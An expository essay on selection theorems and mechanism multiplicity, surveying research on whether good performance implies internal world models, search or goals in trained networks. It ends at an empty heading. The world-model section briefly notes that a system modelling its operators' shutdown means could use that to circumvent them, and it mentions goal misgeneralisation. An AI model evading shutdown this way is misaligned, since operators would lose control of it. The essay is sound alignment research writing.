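# Mechanism Multiplicity and Structural Predictions about Trained AI

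## Selection theorems and what they predict about trained networks

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what a selection process tends to produce. Natural selection, neural network training and market competition all keep some candidates and discard others according to how well they perform. A selection theorem identifies a property that the survivors must have, or will probably have, if they perform well in some broad class of environments. John Wentworth introduced the term in 2021. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have since used such theorems to argue that capable systems must contain a model of their environment, or plan by search, or have goals.

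A network's *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces its behaviour. Networks that perform equally well can have different mechanisms, which is called *mechanism multiplicity*. If training can end in any of several mechanisms, a proof that starts from performance alone cannot determine which one a network has. It might still establish some structure that all of them share.

### Score, policy, mechanism, weights

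Bubblesort and quicksort are two programs that sort a list of numbers. Bubblesort goes along the list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair that is in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass finds nothing to swap. Quicksort picks one number as a pivot, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and then treats each part the same way. Given 3, 1, 4, 2, bubblesort has 1, 3, 2, 4 after its first pass and the sorted list after its second. Quicksort, with 2 as the pivot, puts the 1 before it and the 3 and 4 after it, which leaves only the 3 and 4 to sort.

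Suppose a tester runs bubblesort and quicksort on a hundred lists and both get every list right. A third program, which sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers, would earn the same score if no list in the test contained a repeat. So the score doesn't determine a program's *policy*, which is its complete input-output behaviour. A sorting program's policy pairs every possible list with an output. Bubblesort and quicksort have the same policy, while the program that drops repeats has a different one. An agent's policy specifies which action it takes after every history of observations and actions and, where people give it instructions, for every instruction.

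The policy in turn does not determine the mechanism. *Behavior versus structure*, by the research group Dovetail, illustrates this with the same pair of programs and the smaller pair x + x and 2x, and connects it to computability theory. A function is a set of input-output pairs, and infinitely many algorithms compute any given computable function. These algorithms can differ in running time. On a shuffled list of 1,000 numbers, bubblesort in the form above makes nearly a million comparisons and quicksort makes about 11,000, but they produce the same output.

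The level below the mechanism is its stored form, which is the text of the code for a program and the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, for a neural network. Renaming every variable in quicksort changes the text but not the algorithm. Swapping two units in one layer of a network, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the computation. Different weights are therefore poor evidence of different mechanisms, and equal scores are poor evidence of the same one. Given the architecture, the weights determine the mechanism, the mechanism determines the policy, and the policy determines the expected score on any particular test. Inferences are safe only in this upward direction, whereas applying a selection theorem to the inside of a network means reasoning downwards.

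### Wentworth's programme

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) asked for the "type signature" of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature states what kind of thing goes in and what kind comes out. A program that sorts numbers, for example, has the signature "list of numbers in, list of numbers out". For an agent, Wentworth also asked what its high-level components are and what data structure could represent each one, such as a utility function (a number attached to each outcome) for its goals. He asked what passes between those components and between them and the environment. He also asked how this abstract picture relates to the neurons or weights that implement it, which he called the question of embedding. A selection theorem typically assumes some of the answers and derives others.

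A selection theorem may describe the best possible strategies, or most of the good ones, without mentioning a selection process. Linking it to selection then takes a separate argument that if one strategy always loses to another, a process that rewards performance should end up with the winner. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth adds the condition that the process must be able to find the better strategy. This condition may not hold for neural networks, since training changes the weights in small steps and can settle well short of the optimum.

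The Kelly criterion is the clearest example of the pattern in his catalogue. A bettor makes a long series of independent bets and can stake anything up to their total wealth each time. Bettors who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at every step achieve, with probability 1, the highest long-run growth rate. For a coin that wins 60% of the time at even odds, that means staking a fifth of one's wealth on each toss. The result implies that, after enough tosses, bettors who act this way will hold most of the money, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to care about the logarithm of wealth.

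Selection theorems are appealing for AI because they might predict the internals of systems that nobody has examined. A researcher who studies the internals of one network often has to start again when the next one comes out. A theorem whose premises concern only performance and environment would apply to the next network as well, and to architectures that do not exist yet. One reader who reviewed Wentworth's post gave this as a main attraction of the approach. Wentworth expected sufficiently good theorems to get researchers most of the way through the hardest parts of alignment, but the results so far are a long way from that.

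In 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and this question motivates the programme. A possible counterexample is a giant table listing the right action for every situation. It might behave like an agent without having agent-like parts, though whatever filled in the table may well have had them. Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, took up the question for systems produced by a selection process, and asked whether they have separate modules for world model, goals and search. He thinks large agents in sufficiently complex environments do.

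Part of Wentworth's reasoning concerns the weights. Evolution and gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, can more easily find a "broad" optimum, where most small changes to the parameters reduce performance only slightly. If a system consists of modules that exchange little information, many changes inside one module leave the rest of the system working as before, so the optimum is broad. That would make modular designs easier to find. Wentworth calls these arguments hand-wavy, and they do not amount to a theorem. They also give more reason to expect modules in general than to expect particular ones.

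In 2022, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof, and Wentworth set out in more detail what would qualify in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). The theorem would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as model size or optimisation power grows. Altair reported in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem* (2024) that there was still no theorem, nor a conjecture precise enough to prove.

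### World models, search and goals

The most frequently predicted structures are easy to see in a chess program. One is a *world model*, which is information sufficient to predict, within a stated error, what follows each action in each state. The chess program's world model is the rules of the game, which give the next position for any position and move. The extent of a system's world model matters for safety because it limits what the system can take into account when planning. A system whose model covers its operators and their means of switching it off has information it could use to circumvent them.

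*Search* means computing an action by generating candidate actions or plans, predicting their results and comparing them. The chess program searches when it tries out lines of play and keeps the best. Search is both useful and worrying because it can find an action that never appeared in anyone's tests.

A *goal* is what a system steers towards across situations, including new ones. The chess program steers towards checkmate. A goal is distinct from the reward, the number that training pushes up, because a network can earn a high reward while steering towards something that only correlated with the reward during training. Of the three structures, the goal bears most directly on safety because it determines what the system uses its predictions and plans to achieve.

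Wentworth's 2022 definitions are stricter. He defines a search process as a subsystem that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and interacts with the rest of the system only through that input and output. The definition doesn't specify how the subsystem finds the plan, and he warns against equating search with listing every action in turn. He defines a world model as a subsystem that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Predictive information spread across an entire network would meet the definition of a world model given above but not Wentworth's, so proving that the information is present doesn't prove that there is a module.

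The mechanism inside a system matters because nobody ever has the system's whole policy. With the whole policy, one could look up the harmful actions and ignore how the system computes them. Dovetail's central argument is that agent-like behaviour on a sample of inputs need not carry over to other inputs, whereas agent-like structure does. *Agent structure problem* argues that either answer to Garrabrant's question would be worth having. If the answer is yes, observers could put a bound on how agentic a system is by watching its performance. If it is no, systems can perform reliably well across many environments without being agents inside, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous. However, a system with no search and no goal of its own can still do damage when used by someone who has both.

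A theorem about good performance also needs a measure of it. Several recent ones use *regret*, the shortfall of an agent's success compared with the best possible agent on the same task. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, derive a world model from a bound of this kind:

$$P_{\text{agent}} \ge (1-\delta)\,P_{\text{best}}$$

Here the left side is the agent's probability of achieving a given goal, P_best is the highest probability any agent could reach, and δ is the permitted shortfall as a fraction of P_best. If the best possible agent succeeds 90% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 81% of the time. Because the agent is measured against the best possible agent, a good agent isn't penalized for a task that is unavoidably hard. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses average regret over tasks instead, and derives both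 world models and a form of memory.

### Behavioural and structural theorems

The conclusion of a *behavioural selection theorem* is only about the policy, while that of a *structural selection theorem* is about the mechanism. For bubblesort, "the output is in ascending order" is a behavioural statement, and "it only compares neighbours" is a structural one.

Most of the well-known selection theorems are behavioural. The Kelly criterion, for example, applies equally to a bettor who calculates expected logarithms before every toss of the 60% coin and to one who has never heard of logarithms and stakes a fifth of their wealth out of habit. On this bet they have the same policy, and their wealth grows at the same rate. The coherence theorems, the most common foundation for models of agents, have the same limit. If no other strategy beats an agent's choices in every situation, an observer can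 describe those choices as maximising expected utility, whether or not anything inside the agent represents a utility or computes a maximum. Some of the confusion here is about terminology. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* reserves "utility maximiser" for an algorithm that maximises utility by construction, which excludes the bettor with the habit. For the 2022 problem, Wentworth ruled that behavioural equivalence "gets no credit".

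A related distinction is between what a system can use and what it must use. Nayebi points out that classical results show that an optimal controller can use a world model, but leave open whether it must. Similarly, quicksort uses pivots to sort a list, but other algorithms, such as bubblesort, sort without them.

A theorem needs a structural assumption to reach a structural conclusion. If it describes an agent only by its inputs and outputs, it has no terms for what happens inside. The "gooder regulator" theorem, Wentworth's repair of an older result about controllers, can reach a conclusion about internal structure because it assumes that information passes through an internal bottleneck.

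Sorting is a familiar example of the same recipe, and the reader who reviewed Wentworth's post proposed it as a model for the whole programme. Assume that a program learns the order of a list only by comparing two items at a time. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orderings. Four different numbers can come in 24 orders, and four comparisons distinguish at most 16, so every such program needs at least five comparisons in the worst case. For n numbers, the lower bound is the base-2 logarithm of n!, which grows roughly as n log n. This bound applies to every comparison sort, including quicksort and bubblesort, so it cannot be used to tell which one is running. It also depends on the assumption that the program sorts by comparing items. A program that sorts digits by counting how often each one occurs is not subject to the bound, even though it produces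 the same outputs.

Similar tricks work for agents. In a reply to Wentworth's 2022 post, Alex Flint started from an agent that first builds a world model and then searches for a plan, and sketched a second agent that does neither as a separate step. The second agent starts with some plan and repeatedly samples a batch of possible world models, scores each on how well it fits the data, and adjusts the plan slightly for each one, in proportion to its score. Flint argued that, if both modelling and planning work by gradient descent, this agent should eventually arrive at the same plan as the first, but its overall picture of the world would not be stored anywhere in its memory. The second agent generally needs more computation, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. Such a proof would need a premise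 about how much computation the agent uses as well as one about its success.

If networks that perform equally well can differ internally as much as Flint's two agents do, what can a theorem about performance show about a network's internals?

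## Equal scores, equal behaviour and different internals

The answer depends on whether the two networks match only on one particular test, as quicksort and the program that drops repeated numbers can, or on every possible input, as quicksort and bubblesort do.

In *equal-score multiplicity*, networks score the same on the tested inputs but behave differently on others. Write D for the test, S_D for the expected score on it, and π_A and π_B for the policies of networks A and B. Then

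$$S_D(\pi_A) = S_D(\pi_B), \quad \text{but } \pi_A(x) \neq \pi_B(x) \text{ for some } x \text{ outside } D$$

In *equal-behaviour multiplicity*, networks behave the same on every input but compute the behaviour differently. With m_A and m_B for the two mechanisms,

$$\pi_A(x) = \pi_B(x) \text{ for every } x, \quad \text{but } m_A \neq m_B$$

Equal-score multiplicity makes a network's behaviour on new inputs uncertain, and more testing can reduce that uncertainty. Equal-behaviour multiplicity creates no such uncertainty, but no input-output test can reveal which mechanism a network has. The difference between mechanisms then matters only when someone looks inside the network or changes it.

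### Many runs with one score

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the standard demonstration of equal-score multiplicity. McCoy and colleagues trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of it and in the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, the benchmark that supplied the training data.

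The same runs were then evaluated on HANS, a test designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "it follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. That gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the runs scored from 0% to 66.2%, and their mean was 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

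Results were fairly consistent across runs in five of the six main categories of HANS, though some were consistently bad. No run scored above 4% on passive sentences, where "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". One run was therefore enough to predict how the others would handle passives, but not how they would handle swaps. Equal scores on MNLI also did not mean identical answers, since two runs agreed on only 93.1% of the examples on average.

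*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 runs, whose HANS scores varied. The runs that did relatively well on word-overlap examples and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, which are low-error regions of weight space with higher error between them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) defined the phenomenon in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. This differs from the more familiar case in which a shortcut improves performance on the training data. For example, a skin lesion classifier may rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Because the marks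 help on the training data, every good run should share the fault. In an underspecified pipeline, the shortcut and the intended solution fit the training data about equally well, so something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which one the model learns.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ImageNet score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. The variation between copies depended much on the stress test, since changes in brightness produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

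In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how this variation changes with model size. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into high-accuracy and low-accuracy clusters, and the share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Single-layer models never generalised, however wide they were, although they added numbers of the lengths used in training perfectly.

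Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. After an early period of divergence, the larger models' predictions converged again, while the smaller models' never did. Scale may therefore reduce equal-score multiplicity, but this result concerns only outputs, and models can compute the same outputs in different ways.

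The BERT runs show that a selection theorem cannot distinguish networks that use syntax from networks that match words if its only premise is a score of 84% on MNLI. It would need a premise that covers a wider range of sentences. Predictions about goals have the same weakness, and the corresponding failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the image shows the network's entire behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that produced them. The other has the same architecture, but the researchers trained it from random weights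 by gradient descent. Its target was the skull on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels, which it matches almost exactly.

The two networks have little in common internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. The researchers then varied single weights and redrew the image. In the Picbreeder network, varying some weights opened the mouth or closed an eye, and the image still looked like a skull. In the copy, the changes produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation* because it computes one regularity in several unconnected places and mixes up features that should vary separately.

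The researchers also moved the weights in random directions to test whether the copy was just as orderly along directions that combine many weights. The contrast remained, and they found it again in images of a butterfly and an apple. Three images from an unusual website are a small sample, but they are enough to show that two networks can behave almost identically and still respond differently to changes in their weights.

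Further training also changes the weights, so mechanism can matter even when behaviour is identical. Suppose network A stores the number 5 once and uses it as the radius of both eyes in a face, while network B stores it twice, once for each eye. They draw the same face. A developer then trains both on pictures that show only the left half of the face, with an eye of radius 6. Training changes A's one number to 6, so both of its eyes grow. In B only the left eye grows, and the face becomes lopsided. The two networks had the same policy before this training and have different policies after it, so anyone who wants to predict an AI system's behaviour after fine-tuning or editing needs to know more than its current policy.

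Kumar and colleagues go further and argue that fractured representations harm generalisation, creativity and later learning in large models, but they didn't test this. Their experiment measured how sensitive the skull image is to weight changes, which doesn't establish what gradient descent would do next. Their evidence from language models is also hard to interpret. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. GPT-4 may have one procedure for adding or several that now all work, and correct totals alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

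Networks that went through the same training can also behave identically but differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd. There are only 64 such sequences, and all 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. To find where a network stores the running answer, the researchers copied the activations of some of its six hidden units from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output matched the copied state. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

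However, this count is weak evidence that networks use different algorithms. Two networks could use the same algorithm but spread the running answer over different numbers of units. The count also depends on the 90% threshold, and He and colleagues saw it change during training while accuracy stayed the same.

### One network, many explanations

Showing that two networks use different algorithms requires identifying the algorithm each one uses, which is difficult even for very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to list all or nearly all of the candidate explanations. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

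They listed every *circuit* in the network, meaning a part that connects inputs to output, and ran each one on its own. Of these, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, consistently with its activations, and found about 536 on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

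As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, but still left far more than one. A wider range of tasks therefore seems to narrow down the possible explanations.

These are all rival explanations of a single network, so they do not show that networks trained alike differ. The same algorithm found in two places also counts as two explanations in the totals. Méloux and colleagues show that the usual tests for whether a network implements a given algorithm are too lenient to single out one explanation. This weakens some claims that two networks use different algorithms, as well as claims that they share one.

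Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by comparing whole families of networks. They propose calling two interpretations equivalent if and only if their implementations are equivalent, so that any network that fits one also fits the other. In one experiment, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list first and two that count duplicates. They generated 100 transformers for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and scored how hard it was to tell pairs of procedures apart by the networks' internal activations, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting procedure paired with a counting one scored 0.01.

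Whether two of these networks "do the same thing" depends on how finely one describes them. Both may sort a list, for example, but do it in different ways. Sun and Toneva include the level of description in their definition of equivalence, and argue that the notion does not work unless a level is specified.

### The argument from multiplicity

The objection to structural selection theorems can now be set out in steps:

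1. A structural selection theorem infers an internal property I from good performance.
2. Networks that perform equally well can have different mechanisms.
3. Therefore nobody can infer I from good performance.

Networks that perform equally well can have different internals. Networks trained to do modular addition, for instance, have learned at least two algorithms, known as the Clock and the Pizza. Such differences don't by themselves refute a theorem of the form "every network that meets performance condition P has property I", because only a network that meets P and lacks I would refute it. Two networks can differ in other ways and still share I, just as bubblesort and quicksort are different algorithms subject to the same lower bound on comparisons.

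Closing the gap requires a second premise that networks meeting P differ in I itself, which is true for some properties. He and colleagues constructed a network of four noisy units that each take input from all the others, and a chain of four units with no feedback loops. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give identical probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them in about 17 trials. They also prove that, for any one chosen delay, every recurrent network has a loop-free counterpart that matches it at that delay.

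Therefore, no theorem can derive feedback loops from behaviour at a single delay. One could derive them from the stronger premise that the task needs unlimited memory, because a finite network without loops that reads one symbol at a time can respond only to a limited stretch of the past.

If a theorem's proof is correct and researchers still find different mechanisms in networks that perform well, there are three ways to reconcile the proof with the finding.

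One is that all the networks have I because I is coarse. Some evidence suggests that coarse structure can survive a change of seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four language models trained from different seeds and found the same large-scale internal layout in all of them, although part of it developed in different stages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar result for networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a square. These networks consistently used one general algorithm, but the representations they used in it varied with the seed. *Position* (2026), which argues for more study of training dynamics, concludes that a scientific theory has to describe mechanisms at a level of abstraction that doesn't vary. A handful of similar runs can't show that good performance requires the shared structure, because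 the networks also share an architecture and training data. A coarser property also reveals less about each network, because it covers more of them.

The theorem's premises may also be false for these networks. If a theorem required good performance on every kind of sentence pair, it would apply to none of McCoy's 100 runs, because all of them failed on passives. Differences among the runs would then not count against the theorem, but it couldn't be used to predict anything about the runs either.

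This option is not available when two networks have exactly the same policy. Any condition on behaviour then holds for both or for neither, so if both meet it and one lacks I, the theorem is false. Behaviour alone implies only what all implementations of a policy have in common. Proving anything more requires an assumption about structure or training.

The remaining possibility is that someone has read I as more specific than what the proof established. We can infer from the image that both skull networks contain enough information to draw a nearly symmetrical skull, but not whether a network stores the shared shape once and uses it for both sides. The Picbreeder network does this and the copy does not. "Represents the symmetry" could mean either claim. "Contains a world model" is at least as ambiguous, particularly if a network's states can be mapped onto the model's states in any way at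 all.

A theorem about what training will *probably* produce is harder to refute, because a single exception doesn't count against it. Its truth depends on how often exceptions occur, which depends on the training process as well as on performance. In the skull example, Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before anything that looked like a skull, and later images inherited it, whereas gradient descent fitted a network directly to the finished image. Kumar and colleagues think this history explains much of the internal difference between the two networks. If they are right, a theorem would need a premise about the path training takes to predict which internal organisation to expect.

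## Several algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition is simple enough for researchers to follow a network's computation from input to output, but they disagree about whether networks do it in one way or several. Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Clocks add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Many of the experiments use p = 59, where 30 + 40 gives 11.

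The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58, computes a score for each possible answer c, and outputs the answer with the highest score. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all. Two networks that get every sum right have the same policy, and any internal difference between them is a case of equal-behaviour multiplicity.

### Two ways to add on a circle

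A network stores each number as a list of weights, its *embedding*. The weights start out random, so they contain no trace of the fact that 8 comes after 7. After training, the embeddings often lie on circles. On one such circle, the number a has the position

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where the whole number k is the circle's *frequency*. At frequency 1, the numbers run around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock with 59 hours. At frequency 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies.

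The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles of a and b. It can do this with the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

which require multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. It then scores each answer c by how close its angle is to the sum:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. Neel Nanda and others found this algorithm in a small transformer in 2023.

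Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second algorithm. The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. Their midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so it is enough to find out which line the midpoint is on. There are two complications. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, and the line's angle is only half the angle of the answer. Absolute values solve both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and stays the same when t changes by half a turn. They are also easy to build from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting score is approximately

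$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes some sums much harder than others. For example, with p = 59 and frequency 1, the two numbers in the sum 30 + 1 lie almost opposite each other on the circle. They differ by 29, so the factor is cos(29π/59), or about 0.027. The right answer, 31, scores 0.027, and its neighbours 30 and 32 score only 0.00015 less. On the same circle, the Clock algorithm would give 31 a lead of 0.0057. A little noise in the weights is enough to make a single Pizza circle get this sum wrong.

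Other circles can make up for this. At frequency 2, the factor for the same pair is 0.999. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined had its main circles at frequencies 3, 17 and 44, where a difference of 29 gives factors of 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39. The network's accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. Their Clock network got every sum right with three circles.

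### The evidence for two algorithms

The Clock network was a one-layer transformer with ordinary *attention*, which computes from the inputs how much weight to give each of them and so lets the network multiply one input by another. The Pizza network had the same design but constant attention weights, so it could only add the embeddings before passing them to its ReLU units.

Zhong and colleagues first compared how small changes to each embedding affect the scores. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, changing a's embedding has the same effect as making the same change to b's. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity of the two effects, which they call gradient symmetricity, was 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one.

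They then isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Clock formula fits this well because the two formulas differ only by the extra factor. With one circle isolated, the network also failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

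To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks of different widths with varying mixes of constant and learned attention. More learned attention favoured the Clock, but wider networks needed more of it to learn the Clock. The researchers attribute this to extra width improving the ReLU layers more than it improves attention. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

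Clock and Pizza are also far from a complete list of the algorithms that networks learn. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed the test for circularity, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for future work to analyze.

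### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the supposedly different networks work the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes their shared method as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. Suppose c is between 0 and 90 and leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The first remainder narrows c to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Mathematicians call evenly spaced sets like these two lists *cosets*.

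Because 59 is prime, there are no smaller factors to take remainders by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an *approximate coset*, a run of neighbouring numbers on one of the network's circles. At frequency 20, neighbours differ by 3, because 3 × 20 is 60, which is 1 modulo 59. At frequency 12, they differ by 5. If one circle narrows the answer to 4, 7, 10, 13 or 16 and the other to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, the answer is 10, the only number in both sets. Real units respond over a wider range than in this example, with a strength that falls off with distance, and the network adds up their contributions.

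The paper's evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong's architectures. McCracken and colleagues fitted each first-layer unit with a *simple neuron*, whose input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing the real units with these fits did not reduce accuracy across a wide range of training settings. They also needed waves in a + b to fit the later layers of transformers.

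They also proved how many circles are enough. Suppose the network's scores are sums of cosines with m frequencies drawn at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus a thousand times larger, nine are. The counts they found in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. However, the theorem doesn't show that networks must use so few. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding embeddings or layers reduces the number.

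In the second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) describe the common structure geometrically. A pair of numbers has two angles, one for each number, so the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, while the answers form a circle. They hypothesize that all the architectures compute the same map from torus to circle and differ only in the intermediate steps.

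They proved part of this for layers made of simple neurons. Each unit has a phase for its wave in a and another for its wave in b. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the layer contains the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses, and if they are independent, it contains the whole torus. The layer doesn't contain the Clock's circle of summed angles in either case.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded Zhong's Clock and Pizza networks and examined the inputs to the first layer of ReLU units. For the circles they examined, the inputs formed the Pizza disc in both networks, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. The inputs formed the torus only in a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of summed. They also compared where units respond most strongly in hundreds of trained networks. The distributions for ordinary and constant attention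 were about 0.03 apart on a measure that is zero for identical distributions, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution for the side-by-side design.

This is good evidence that the Clock network did not work as the Clock formula suggests, at least in its first layer. It doesn't show that attention makes no difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found what they call a "very strong difference" between networks with ordinary and constant attention on Zhong's gradient measure, although the two groups overlapped. Some units in the ordinary-attention networks also contained a wave in a + b, which requires some multiplication. The two papers are also not independent, since the first paper's five authors all worked on the second.

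### Rival explanations of the same networks

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn *group multiplication*, of which modular addition is a special case. In the main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm that generalises the Clock. It uses a *representation*, which assigns each rearrangement a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c. The score for c is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries. If c is right, that matrix is the identity and the sum is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations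 and the score is twice the Clock's.

In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The representations a network learned varied with the random seed. They concluded that networks share general principles on this task but not particular circuits.

Dashiell Stander and others studied the same task in 2024 and reached a different conclusion. They found units that respond equally to every member of a coset, and argued that the network narrows down the answer using cosets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to third place".

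In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. They wrote programs that read a network's weights and use an explanation of the network to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation captures enough of the mechanism, the program should guarantee a high accuracy and run faster than a check of every input. They trained 100 networks, all of which showed the patterns that both earlier teams had reported. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the representation explanation either.

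Their own explanation combines the two. The matrices in a network's representation permute a small set of vectors, and the units' weights come from those vectors. A proof based on this explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time of testing every input. For about half the networks, it gave no useful guarantee. Many of these departed from the explanation in ways Wu and colleagues could identify, such as leaving out some of the terms it requires. A low guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may lose information.

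So the earlier teams had each described part of the same weights. As with Méloux's XOR network, their competing explanations did not mean that there were different algorithms. Networks did differ, but in other respects.

### Predicted from performance or found inside?

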